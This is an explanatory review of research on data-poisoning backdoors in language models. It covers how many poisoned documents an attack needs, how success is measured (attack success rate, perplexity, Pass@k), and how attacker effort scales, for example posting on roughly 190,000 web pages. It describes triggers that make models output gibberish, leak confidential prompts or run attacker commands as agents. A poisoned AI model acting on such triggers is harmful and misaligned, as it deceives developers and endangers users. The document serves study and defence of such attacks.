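# Measuring the effort a data-poisoning attack takes: poisoned examples, placement and time

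## How data poisoning works and what the attacker spends

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker writes or alters some of the examples that a developer trains a machine-learning model on, so that the model learns behaviour the attacker chose. The attacker never touches the finished model. The first known poisoning attack, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, was in 2006 and targeted a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Developers now train large language models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) scraped from the public web. That is more text than any staff could read, and some of it comes from pages that anyone can edit.

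Each training item that the attacker wrote or altered counts as one poisoned example, whether it is a web document, an instruction with its answer, or a pair of ranked answers. The number of examples an attack needs and the difficulty of placing them depend first on which stage of training the attacker can reach.

### Who can write to the training data

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer trains the model to predict the next token of ordinary text, and the result can continue a passage fluently but makes a poor assistant. Everything after that is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on instructions paired with good answers, so that it learns to respond the same way. Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt and a label marking which one a person preferred. The older method, reinforcement learning from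 human feedback (RLHF), fits a second model, called a reward model, to those labels and then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Finally, many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing a working command, and reinforce the attempts that pass.

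In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then on instruction data, then with DPO on safety preferences, and finally with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They assume the attacker can poison only the web text, because developers usually curate post-training data in private.

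It is reasonable to assume by default that an attacker poisons the pretraining data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or post on Reddit, whereas companies often check their fine-tuning data by hand. But attackers may be able to reach the later stages too. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that an attacker could infiltrate them, but add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less. Preference labels also come from people. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier attack called RankPoison, in which a malicious annotator flips some of the labels and the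 resulting model writes noticeably longer answers. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives an attacker the least opportunity to insert text, since the model produces the answers itself. The attacker would have to tamper with the tasks or the checking program. Hu and colleagues took their training environment from an open-source project, so even this stage can depend on outsiders' work.

Zhang and colleagues accept that direct access to post-training data allows more potent attacks, but they study pretraining because its data is easier to reach, so more people could carry out an attack.

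### Backdoors, planted beliefs and general damage

Most of the attacks whose effort researchers have measured plant a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, …, pretraining lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), which makes each token a little more probable given the tokens before it. If a rare phrase appears in a few hundred documents and the same kind of text follows it every time, each of those documents makes the model more likely to produce that text after that phrase. Hardly any clean documents contain the phrase, so hardly any directly counteract this effect. With enough repetition the model learns the association. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant one simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

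Researchers have used particular tokens, whole sentences and writing styles as triggers, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). Without the trigger, the backdoor stays hidden. Zhang and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish on a trigger and then prompted them without it. By their measure of fluency, the output was indistinguishable from that of clean models. A developer who ran the usual tests without knowing the trigger would find nothing wrong.

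The drawback of this concealment is that someone or something must later put the trigger into the model's input. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks on predictive models that require control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use. But Hu and colleagues also tested triggers made of ordinary text that a victim's own files could supply, so the attacker would not have to insert them.

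A planted belief works without any trigger. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the poisoned documents consistently favour one product over a rival, or state a false fact, and the attacker hopes that the model will repeat this to everyone who asks. The attack can reach every user, but any user can also discover the false answer. If the false claim contradicts a well-known fact, the poisoned documents must also compete with plenty of clean text in the corpus, a problem that a rare trigger phrase does not face. The number of examples needed for a backdoor therefore probably does not carry over to a belief.

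General degradation is a still cruder attack, meant to make the model worse at everything, for instance by attaching wrong labels to training examples. NIST notes that this may take a large percentage of the data. It is also hard to hide, because a drop in overall quality usually shows up in the performance figures that developers already monitor. The gibberish attack that both Zhang and Souly study is called "denial of service", which sounds like general degradation, but it is a backdoor because the model produces gibberish only when the trigger appears. The effort it takes should therefore be grouped with that of other backdoors.

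### What the attacker has, and what it costs

Security researchers begin by defining a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can add arbitrary documents amounting to 0.1% of the pretraining data, or a billion tokens in every trillion. This share is called the poisoning rate. The attacker cannot choose where in training the documents appear, does not know the model's architecture and cannot influence post-training. Souly and colleagues give the attacker a fixed number of poisoned examples instead of a share of the data.

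Other threat models give the attacker different powers. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) lets the attacker choose how many poisoned examples to add and when during training to add them. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) only lets the attacker add new data, because changing existing data would normally require breaking into the developer's database.

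Some studies assume that the attacker controls an unrealistic share of the training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports that most poisoning papers altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and contrasts this with the access that practitioners describe. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 10% would be 100 billion tokens of the attacker's own text. An attack that works under such conditions may still help explain how models learn, but it provides very little evidence of what an outsider could do.

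Writing the poisoned examples is probably the smallest part of an outside attacker's effort now, since Hu and colleagues had a language model write theirs. Getting them into the training data is harder, but for a long time researchers assumed the attacker could do it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) complain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an enormous literature starts from an attacker who can already modify the dataset. Anthropic, the AI company that collaborated on the Souly study, says attackers were already limited mainly by the process of getting their text included, and only secondarily by the number of examples.

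Getting poisoned examples into a dataset can cost money, as when an attacker buys control of web addresses that the dataset already lists. It can also take time, since a page may have to stay up until a crawler visits, or an edit may have to appear shortly before a snapshot and escape removal by moderators until then. At the fine-tuning stage, the attacker mainly needs access, for example through a job with a contractor. Gaining access may take months, but the attacker may then be able to add many examples with little extra effort.

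The attacker also risks detection. Souly and colleagues require the backdoor to stay covert, which means leaving the model's ordinary behaviour intact. The poisoned text must also get past any filters or moderators, and each additional example gives them another chance to catch it. The attacker is at a further disadvantage because, as Anthropic points out, they must commit to their examples before the defender, who can then examine both the dataset and the trained model.

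There is no standard way to compare the effort of planting a hundred examples from inside a contractor with that of planting a thousand pages on the open web, and a count of examples leaves out most of that effort. Most experiments can still provide only a count, because a researcher can vary the number of poisoned examples in a training run far more easily than the number of months an attacker is willing to wait.

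### Why measure cost at all

If a defence cannot rule out poisoning, it is useful to know how much more effort the attacker needs to get past it. A proof that the defence stops poisoning altogether would be better, and cryptographers can prove something like this for some of their systems. But according to NIST, no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and developers mostly adopt mitigations because they appear to work in practice.

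In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) measured how much poison an attack needs in image and text classifiers, which are simpler systems than chatbots. They poisoned a growing percentage of the training data and looked for the point at which the model rapidly begins to learn a backdoor. Since nobody knows in advance which backdoor a real attacker will choose, they tested an artificially easy one, with a trigger too large for any realistic attack. Backdoors that are harder to learn should need more poison, so the result serves as a minimum. Searching for better training settings raised that minimum by a factor of three to five, with a slight loss of accuracy, but the attack remained possible. The same comparison can be made with counts of examples, as the ratio of the number needed with the defence to the number needed without it.

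Whether a three- to fivefold increase in the poison needed would deter attackers depends on whether their costs are roughly proportional to the amount of data they compromise, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explicitly assume. This is plausible where each contributor has a quota, because each extra batch of examples needs another account that the attacker must create, maintain and hide from moderators. It is much less plausible where a single payment lets the attacker add any amount of data. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who can guarantee the inclusion of one web page and could always make that page bigger. A defence that tripled the amount of poison needed would add almost nothing to that attacker's costs.

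### One attack, three budgets

The number of poisoned examples depends on where they are counted. Suppose an attacker publishes 1,000 web pages, each pairing the same trigger with the same behaviour. A crawler collects 300 of them, and 250 remain after the developer removes duplicates and low-quality pages. The attacker had to write and host 1,000 pages, someone searching the raw crawl could find at most 300, and the model trains on 250. The poison budget, strictly defined as the number of poisoned examples the attacker can place in the training data, is therefore 250.

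Laboratory figures nearly always count the poisoned documents in the training data. Zhang, Souly and Hu all put their documents straight into that data, so they had no crawler or moderator to get past. Such experiments can establish a required budget, the smallest poison budget at which the attack succeeds in the setting tested. Reading a required budget of 250 as "250 pages on the web" would understate our attacker's work by a factor of four. Such a reading could occasionally overstate the work instead, because developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, as Zhang and colleagues mention, and the model may therefore see one surviving page from a favoured source several times.

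The attacker can be sure only of how many poisoned pages they published. They may be able to look up those pages in a public crawl, but they can't see which ones the developer removes during cleaning. A prudent attacker would therefore publish more pages than they expect to need, which increases the risk of discovery.

The three numbers also respond to different defences. Suppose the attack needs all 250 surviving examples, and the developer adopts a stricter filter that lets only 125 through. If the proportions hold, the attacker must now publish 2,000 pages. The attacker would also have to publish 2,000 pages if the developer kept the original filter but changed the training procedure so that the attack needed 500 examples. Both defences double the number of pages, but only the change in training raises the number of examples the attack needs. An experiment that inserted its poison after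 the cleaning step would therefore show no effect from the stricter filter.

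## Deciding when an attack has succeeded

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on what the researcher counts as success. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a small language model to sort prompts into harmless ones and "prompt injections", which are texts written to hijack an AI system. The training data included poisoned examples that taught the model to label an injection harmless whenever it contained a trigger phrase. On average, 15 poisoned examples got 31% of triggered injections past the model, 19 got 56% past, and 23 got 92% past. The attack therefore needs about 15, 19 or 23 poisoned examples, depending on whether success means a rate of 30%, 50% or 90%.

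None of these is the correct figure in general, but comparisons have to use the same criterion on both sides. Suppose a researcher measures the undefended model at the 50% criterion and gets 19, then tests a defence at the 90% criterion and gets 23. The defence would appear to increase the attacker's effort by 21% even if it had no effect.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of mistake is common in research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. They liken it to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Two success rates are comparable only if the researchers used the same definition of success, an equally reliable judge, the same kind of test prompts and the same way of combining repeated attempts. Poisoning studies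 often define success differently. *SilentCall* (2026) counts a backdoor as installed at a success rate of 90%, while Souly and colleagues use 80% in one experiment and a measure of gibberish in another.

### Success with the trigger and silence without it

Researchers usually measure success by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. A model that misbehaves on every prompt has an ASR of 100% but no working backdoor, so researchers also report clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally.

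*ToxScreen* (2026) shows why both are necessary. Its backdoors made models of 8 and 12 billion parameters comply with requests they should refuse in 72% to 82% of triggered prompts, but the models also complied with 23% to 45% of prompts without the trigger. The trigger was responsible only for the difference, so the triggered rate alone overstates its effect. A developer might well refuse to release such a model even without discovering the backdoor.

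Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when a prompt contains a similar but different trigger. One of their fine-tuned models had an ASR of 96%, a clean accuracy of 100% and a near-trigger accuracy of 93%, so about one in fourteen prompts with a similar trigger activated the backdoor. In their pretraining experiments, poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged but lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat. A backdoor that responds to similar triggers is a problem for the attacker, because a defender can find it without guessing the exact trigger.

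How precise a backdoor appears depends heavily on which imitations of the trigger the researcher tries. Lelle's trigger was a citation of one technical standard. The model responded 96% of the time to citations of other standards from the same series, so a test using only those would make the backdoor look very imprecise. It responded only 17% of the time to similar-looking citations from other organisations, which would make the backdoor look fairly precise.

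Researchers also have to decide which outputs show the attacker's behaviour. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the poisoned models began their answers to triggered harmful requests with "Sure" almost every time, but gave harmful content in only 60% to 80% of cases. If the attacker wants the harmful content, the lower figure is the success rate. Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor makes an agent run a command, searched the output for that command and then had another language model check whether it would work. The second model judged 98.5% of the commands usable with one trigger and 93.7% with the other, so the text search overstated success only slightly.

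Some behaviours are impossible to score at the stage where the poisoning happens. A model fresh from pretraining will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger, because nobody has yet trained it to refuse. To test a backdoor that bypasses refusal, Souly and colleagues would have had to finish pretraining every model and then add safety training. For pretraining they instead chose gibberish and a switch from English to German, which they could measure at any point. Their well-known figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a behaviour they chose partly because it was easy to measure.

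### Perplexity

To score gibberish, researchers use perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens it is

exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, as though the model had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity and randomly chosen tokens have a very high one.

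Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with the trigger and without it, and measured how much the trigger raised the average perplexity. They count a rise above 50 as success because the text is then noticeably degraded. This threshold is a judgement, but a threshold of 100 or 150 would have led to the same main conclusion, because with 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

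A rise in average perplexity is still harder to interpret than an ASR. An average rise of 60 could mean that all 300 continuations got somewhat worse, or that 30 of them rose by 600 and the other 270 were normal. A model that repeated one word endlessly would also have low perplexity, because its output would be very predictable despite being useless. No formula converts a rise in perplexity into a success rate, so the budgets required to produce gibberish and harmful compliance are based on different scales of success, even in the same study.

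### One attempt or thirty-two

Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same triggered prompt may produce the attack one time and not the next. Pass@k is the share of prompts for which at least one of k sampled outputs shows the attacker's behaviour. If each sample from prompt i has a chance pᵢ of producing the attack, the chance that at least one of k independent samples does so is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The expected Pass@k is the average of this chance over all the prompts, so the expected Pass@1 is the average of the pᵢ.

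Hu and colleagues drew 32 outputs for each of about 1,000 prompts. Pass@1 is the chance that the attack succeeds in a single output, and Pass@32 is the chance that it succeeds in at least one of 32. For their model of 4 billion parameters, a trigger made of ordinary text gave a Pass@1 of 50.9% and a Pass@32 of 92.7%. A trigger made of a rare string gave 1.8% and 10.5%. Pass@32 therefore overstates the risk to a user who sends a single triggered request, which is about 50% for the ordinary-text trigger.

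The attack's successes with the rare string were also spread unevenly across prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of producing the attack, Pass@32 would be about 44% (1 − 0.982³²). If 1.8% of prompts always produced it and the rest never did, Pass@32 would be 1.8%. The reported 10.5% is much closer to the second case. About nine in ten prompts never produced the attack in 32 attempts, and the others produced it about 17% of the time.

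These figures are averages over three training runs, and averaging a weak backdoor with a strong one could create some of this unevenness by itself. But the strongest run was also uneven on its own. Its Pass@1 was about 4% and its Pass@32 was 20%, whereas equal chances would have given a Pass@32 of about 73%.

Hu and colleagues prefer Pass@32 because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. This is a good reason to count repeated attempts, but Pass@32 repeats the same prompt. It fits an attacker whose trigger sits in a file that an automated job reads every night with the same instructions. An attacker who reaches 32 users with 32 different requests is more likely to succeed, because each new request might be one of the susceptible ones. With a Pass@1 of 1.8%, the chance of at least one success across 32 randomly chosen requests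 is the full 44%, so Pass@32 substantially understates the danger from this attacker.

Pass@1 is therefore the more useful starting figure in most cases. It is the share of encounters in which the attack works, which is what matters to an attacker who wants to make a product unusable or to hit one particular victim who will ask only once. Readers can also use it to calculate the chance of at least one success over many varied encounters, and one success is enough for an attacker who wants a foothold on any one machine.

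Repetition also increases the attacker's risk of exposure. When Hu and colleagues replaced the rare string in its prompts with a harmless identifier, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. That is an excellent result for a laboratory test, but at that rate a million such prompts would set off the attack up to 600 times without the trigger.

Pass@k also depends on temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of zero, the model gives essentially the same answer every time, so a prompt either always produces the attack or never does, and Pass@32 equals Pass@1. Chouldechova and colleagues tested jailbreaks on 100 harmful prompts and found that the average success of a single attempt barely changed with temperature, except at the highest settings, but the success chances of individual prompts became much more varied. Two studies could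 therefore report similar Pass@1 but very different Pass@32 only because they sampled at different temperatures.

### Why a required budget is a range

Researchers can test only a few poison budgets (numbers of poisoned documents), and the minimum that works usually falls between two of them. Souly and colleagues tried 100, 250 and 500 documents in their main pretraining experiments. The attack failed with 100 and worked with 250, so the minimum is between 101 and 250, provided that extra poison never weakens the attack. If the true minimum were 120, reporting 250 as the requirement would overstate the number of documents an attacker needs by a factor of about two.

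More tests would narrow the range, but each one means training more models. This takes little compute for Lelle's classifier and a great deal for a 13-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. Lelle first tested a coarse set of budgets, in which 10 poisoned examples had almost no effect and 25 gave complete success, and then tested every number from 15 to 24. Each result below is an average over three training runs.

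| Poisoned examples | Mean ASR | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31% | 9 points |
| 16 | 31% | 7 points |
| 17 | 39% | 8 points |
| 18 | 46% | 14 points |
| 19 | 56% | 6 points |
| 20 | 73% | 17 points |
| 21 | 79% | 16 points |
| 22 | 69% | 22 points |
| 23 | 92% | 2 points |
| 24 | 94% | 6 points |

The runs at each budget differ only in their random seed, a number that in Lelle's case determined which examples were poisoned, the initial values of the weights being trained, and the order of the data. The average falls from 79% to 69% between 21 and 22 examples. The extra example is very unlikely to have weakened the attack, and it's much more likely that three runs are too few to give a reliable average. With a standard deviation of 22 points, a single run at 22 examples could easily land near 50% or 90%. Someone who trained only one model per budget might have put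 the 90% threshold anywhere from about 20 to 25 examples.

Seeds can matter far more than this. In the three runs behind Hu and colleagues' 1.8%, Pass@1 ranged from 0.2% to 4.0%, a twentyfold difference with the same amount of poison. When they reduced the poison and trained only one model at each level, Pass@32 was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. They attribute this reversal to noise, which seems right, but it means we can't tell from these two runs how much the attack weakens between those amounts.

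Papers also differ in how they combine results across seeds. Lelle reports means, while Souly and colleagues highlight the median of five runs in their main fine-tuning experiments. A median can show complete success even when two of the five runs failed. A real attacker cannot choose the developer's seed and so needs a budget that works for nearly all seeds. A cautious defender should look at the smallest budget that works for at least one seed. A mean or median gives neither budget, and the two could be far apart.

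### Hard targets behind a good average

Success also depends on the attacker's target. A targeted attack has no trigger and tries to make a model misclassify one specific input, such as a photograph, without affecting how it handles other inputs. Researchers normally test such attacks on randomly chosen targets and report the average. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the attacks look more dependable than they are.

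Xu and colleagues worked with image classifiers, mainly ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could make imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images. The researchers took 100 photographs of planes and tried to make the classifier assign each one to each of the nine wrong classes, with eight training runs per attempt. The average attack success rate was 79%, but results varied widely between attacks: 59% succeeded in every run, and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs.

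Targets that an unpoisoned model classified correctly throughout training, across many seeds, were the hardest to attack. On the same dataset and with the same attack, ten of the easiest targets reached an ASR of 70% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, while ten of the hardest needed a rate of 1.5%, fifteen times as much. Raising the rate to 5% increased the ASR for the hardest targets to only about 73%.

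Xu and colleagues also propose two ways to estimate the difficulty of a target without running an attack. The first, poisoning distance, measures how far a clean model's weights must move before the model misclassifies the target. Let w be the clean weights and g the gradient, the direction of weight change that most quickly increases the model's error if the attacker's chosen class is treated as correct. Moving against g makes that class more likely. The poisoning distance δ is the smallest step η for which a model with weights w − ηg assigns the target to the attacker's class. To find δ, they double the step until the answer changes, then repeatedly halve the remaining interval.

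Their lower bound on the budget starts from these shifted weights, w′. Training can settle at w′ only if the pulls from all the training examples cancel out there. The clean examples pull the weights away, so the poisoned ones must pull back equally hard, and there is a limit to how much a given share of poison can contribute. The bound on the poisoning rate is

τ = max( ⟨w′, G⟩ / C, 0 ),

where G is the average gradient of the clean data at w′, ⟨w′, G⟩ is the inner product of the two, and C is a constant that depends only on the number of classes. For one photograph and all nine wrong classes, calculating δ takes 1.3 seconds and calculating τ about 30 seconds. A real attack that trains the model from scratch can take well over an hour.

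Both measures are better for ranking targets than for predicting a budget. For each of the ten classes, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong class that was hardest to induce with the one that was easiest. The average δ put the two in the right order for eight classes, and so did the average τ. For planes, τ averaged 0.24% for the hardest wrong class, yet the attack succeeded only 57% of the time with a poisoning rate of 1%. τ also applies only to reaching the particular weights w′. An attacker would be content with any weights that produce the wrong answer, and some might take less poison.

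It is also unclear how far the approach extends. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the consistency of a clean model's answers no longer reliably predicted which targets were hard. Xu and colleagues exclude backdoors because, they argue, a backdoor's difficulty depends largely on its trigger. But Hu and colleagues found that, with one trigger and one model, a minority of prompts accounted for all the successes, which suggests that the rest of the prompt matters too. A backdoor's average ASR can therefore hide hard cases in much the same way.

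## Number of poisoned documents or share of the data

An attack that needs a fixed share of the training data becomes harder as datasets grow. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker must supply 100 million tokens when the developer trains on 100 billion, and 10 billion tokens when the developer trains on 10 trillion. If the attack needs a fixed number of documents instead, the attacker doesn't have to supply more of them for a larger dataset. A larger dataset may even make the attack easier, because the developer collects text from more places where the attacker can publish. Until late 2025, researchers studying poisoning in pretraining generally described the attacker's power as a share of the data.

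### The 0.1% assumption

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the corpus behind the OLMo family of open models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker controlled 100 million of those tokens. They then turned each model into a chatbot with clean fine-tuning data and DPO, and tested whether the attack survived.

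They tried four attack goals at this rate. With the gibberish backdoor, models answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish. Another backdoor made models repeat their prompts, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. In models above 1 billion parameters, it leaked more text than a hand-written extraction attack. Poisoning meant to plant beliefs about products and facts consistently shifted models towards the attacker's choice. Only the backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests failed. After safety training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

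Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack at poisoning rates of 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% to find the lowest rate that works. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and 0.001% was the lowest rate at which it clearly survived post-training. They chose gibberish because it was their most potent attack, so the other attacks may well need higher rates.

Zhang and colleagues argued that a poisoning rate of 0.1% is realistic because an attacker could reach up to 0.27% through Wikipedia alone. They based this figure on Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the OLMo corpus and an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Zhang's experiments could not test whether attackers need a certain share of the data or a certain number of tokens, because every model trained on the same amount of data. A rate of 0.001% always meant one million tokens,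 so the results fit either requirement equally well.

### Eight datasets, three budgets

Souly and colleagues varied the size of the dataset to test whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. This amount is called Chinchilla-optimal because it gives roughly the best model for a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They ran every setup with three random seeds, training 72 models in total.

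Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. At every model size, the attack worked with 250 of these documents but failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The table gives the same conversion for all eight combinations, in poisoned tokens per million.

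| Model | Training tokens | Rate with 100 documents (attack failed) | Rate with 250 documents (attack worked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, half data | 6 billion | 28 per million | 70 per million |
| 600M | 12 billion | 14 | 35 |
| 600M, double data | 24 billion | 7 | 18 |
| 2B, half data | 20 billion | 8.4 | 21 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 2B, double data | 80 billion | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 1.2 | 3.0 |
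| 13B | 260 billion | 0.65 | 1.6 |

The number of poisoned documents predicts the outcome in every row, but no poisoning rate separates the successes from the failures. The attack failed at 28 per million in the smallest dataset and worked at 1.6 per million in the largest. Differences between the models don't fully explain this, because the same reversal occurs within a single model size. On the 600-million-parameter model, the attack failed at 28 per million with half the usual data but worked at 18 per million with double. On the 2-billion-parameter model, it failed at 8.4 per million and worked at 5.3.

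The required budget could still be growing slowly with the size of the dataset. In every row it is above 100 and at or below 250, so it could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 while the dataset grew by a factor of 43. If the required budget follows a power of the dataset size, that power is at most log 2.5 / log 43, or about 0.24. The experiment clearly rules out a power of 1, which a fixed share would require. "Near-constant", the word Souly and colleagues use in their title, is therefore a fair description, but testing three budgets is not enough to show that the required budget is constant.

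Anthropic's charts of the training runs suggest that larger models did not need more poisoned documents. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after the trigger once they had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the 600-million-parameter model needed 150 to 250. The gibberish also began at nearly the same count in runs with 250 and 500 poisoned documents, although a model in a 250-document run trains on twice as much clean text between poisoned documents. A total of 100 may have been only slightly too few, at least for the larger models.

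### From gibberish to a general rule

The general claim that an attacker should count poisoned documents and ignore their share of the data goes beyond these results. It depends on several premises, some of which have much better evidence than others.

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, adding clean text must not dilute the poison. The runs with 7 and 13 billion parameters cannot establish this alone, because the model grew along with the dataset, and a larger model might make up for the dilution by learning more from each document. The runs with half and double the data avoid this problem, but at each model size the largest dataset is only four times the smallest.

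Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 5%, on Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point for 300 steps and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Each step covers 1,024 sequences, so the run included about 300 poisoned sequences at the lowest rate and about 15,000 at the highest. A model must be trained on about fifty times as much text at 0.1% as at 5% to encounter the same number of poisoned sequences. Yet models trained on the same number of poisoned sequences switched language about equally often, although the poison was somewhat less efficient when it was densely packed into batches.

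They also let a program search for a formula that fits another set of Pythia runs. These started from three checkpoints, the last of which had seen about four times as much clean text as the first. The result was

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β),

where β is the amount of poison. It appears to count batches made up entirely of poisoned sequences, since the formula then gives a success rate of 14% after one batch and 90% after four, and Souly and colleagues report strong success after four. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula at all. They warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact shape means little, but the missing term agrees with the rest of their evidence.

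One reason to expect the number of poisoned documents to matter more than their share is that a model that goes through its data once learns from each poisoned document once. Adding clean documents reduces the share of poison but lengthens training in the same proportion, so the poison still pushes the model towards the attacker's behaviour the same number of times. The clean text rarely contains the trigger, so it does little to undo the effect. This explanation is only approximate, because Souly and colleagues found that long stretches of training on purely clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor.

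The premise that other behaviours follow the same pattern is much weaker. Souly and colleagues say they tested a narrow subset of behaviours, and they leave open whether more complex ones need more data. Anthropic adds that earlier work found it harder to backdoor code or bypass safety guardrails than to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that Souly and colleagues' result makes it more plausible that someone could poison a data pipeline, but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to secretly send out private data.

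Hu and colleagues' experiments support this. With about 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly's number, their agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts after full post-training. Those documents made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. So whether measured in documents or tokens, a budget large enough to reliably produce gibberish had little effect here. The behaviour was harder to produce and the backdoor also had to survive post-training, but the comparison can't be used to determine how much each contributed.

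Hu's results do not show that the share matters, though, because all their models trained on 100 billion tokens. The count and the share therefore rose and fell together, as in Zhang's experiments. A complex behaviour might need 100,000 documents in a dataset of any size, in which case the required number would still be fixed, only higher. *SilentCall* provides evidence for this from fine-tuning. It reports that a backdoor for an agent never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data.

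Applying these results to frontier models requires further extrapolation. Souly's largest dataset had 260 billion tokens. A dataset of 10 trillion would be 38 times larger, nearly as big a jump as the one from their smallest dataset to their largest. Even if the number of poisoned documents required grew as fast as their results allow, in proportion to dataset size to the power of 0.24, it would rise only to about 600. But that assumes the pattern holds at this scale, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far it will. Souly's models were also all dense, meaning that they use every parameter to process every token. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that frontier systems include much larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

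Souly and colleagues also tested a limited range of training lengths, from 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. A developer who wants a small model that is cheap to run may train it for far longer, and the same number of poisoned documents would then make up a smaller share of the data than in any of their runs at that model size. Zhang's 604-million-parameter model was trained on about 166 tokens per parameter, and the gibberish attack persisted in their experiments at poisoning rates as low as 0.001%. This weakly supports the rule, but that rate amounts to one million poisoned tokens, more than twice as many as Souly and colleagues used.

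The work a real attack takes depends heavily on whether the attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a share of the data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that poison posted in a web page's comments has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training corpus. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting. If the attacker instead needed 0.1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's data, or about 155,000 documents of Souly's average length, they would have to post on about 119 million pages.

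### Documents or tokens

Souly and colleagues established that the amount of poisoned data predicts an attack's success better than its share of the training data, but not whether to measure that amount in documents or tokens. They made all their poisoned documents the same way, so doubling the number of documents also doubled the number of tokens. Their results therefore fit a count of 250 documents and a count of 420,000 tokens equally well, just as Zhang's results fit both a share and a count.

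Comparing the studies gives a weak hint that document length matters. Zhang's gibberish attack worked clearly with one million poisoned tokens but not clearly with 100,000, while Souly's worked with 420,000 and failed with 168,000. The thresholds could easily be the same in tokens but would probably differ in documents, because Zhang's poisoned chats were short. If each chat had about 300 tokens, one million tokens was over 3,000 documents and 100,000 was over 300, which is more than the 250 that were enough for Souly. But Zhang's models had gone through post-training and Souly's had not, which might explain the whole difference.

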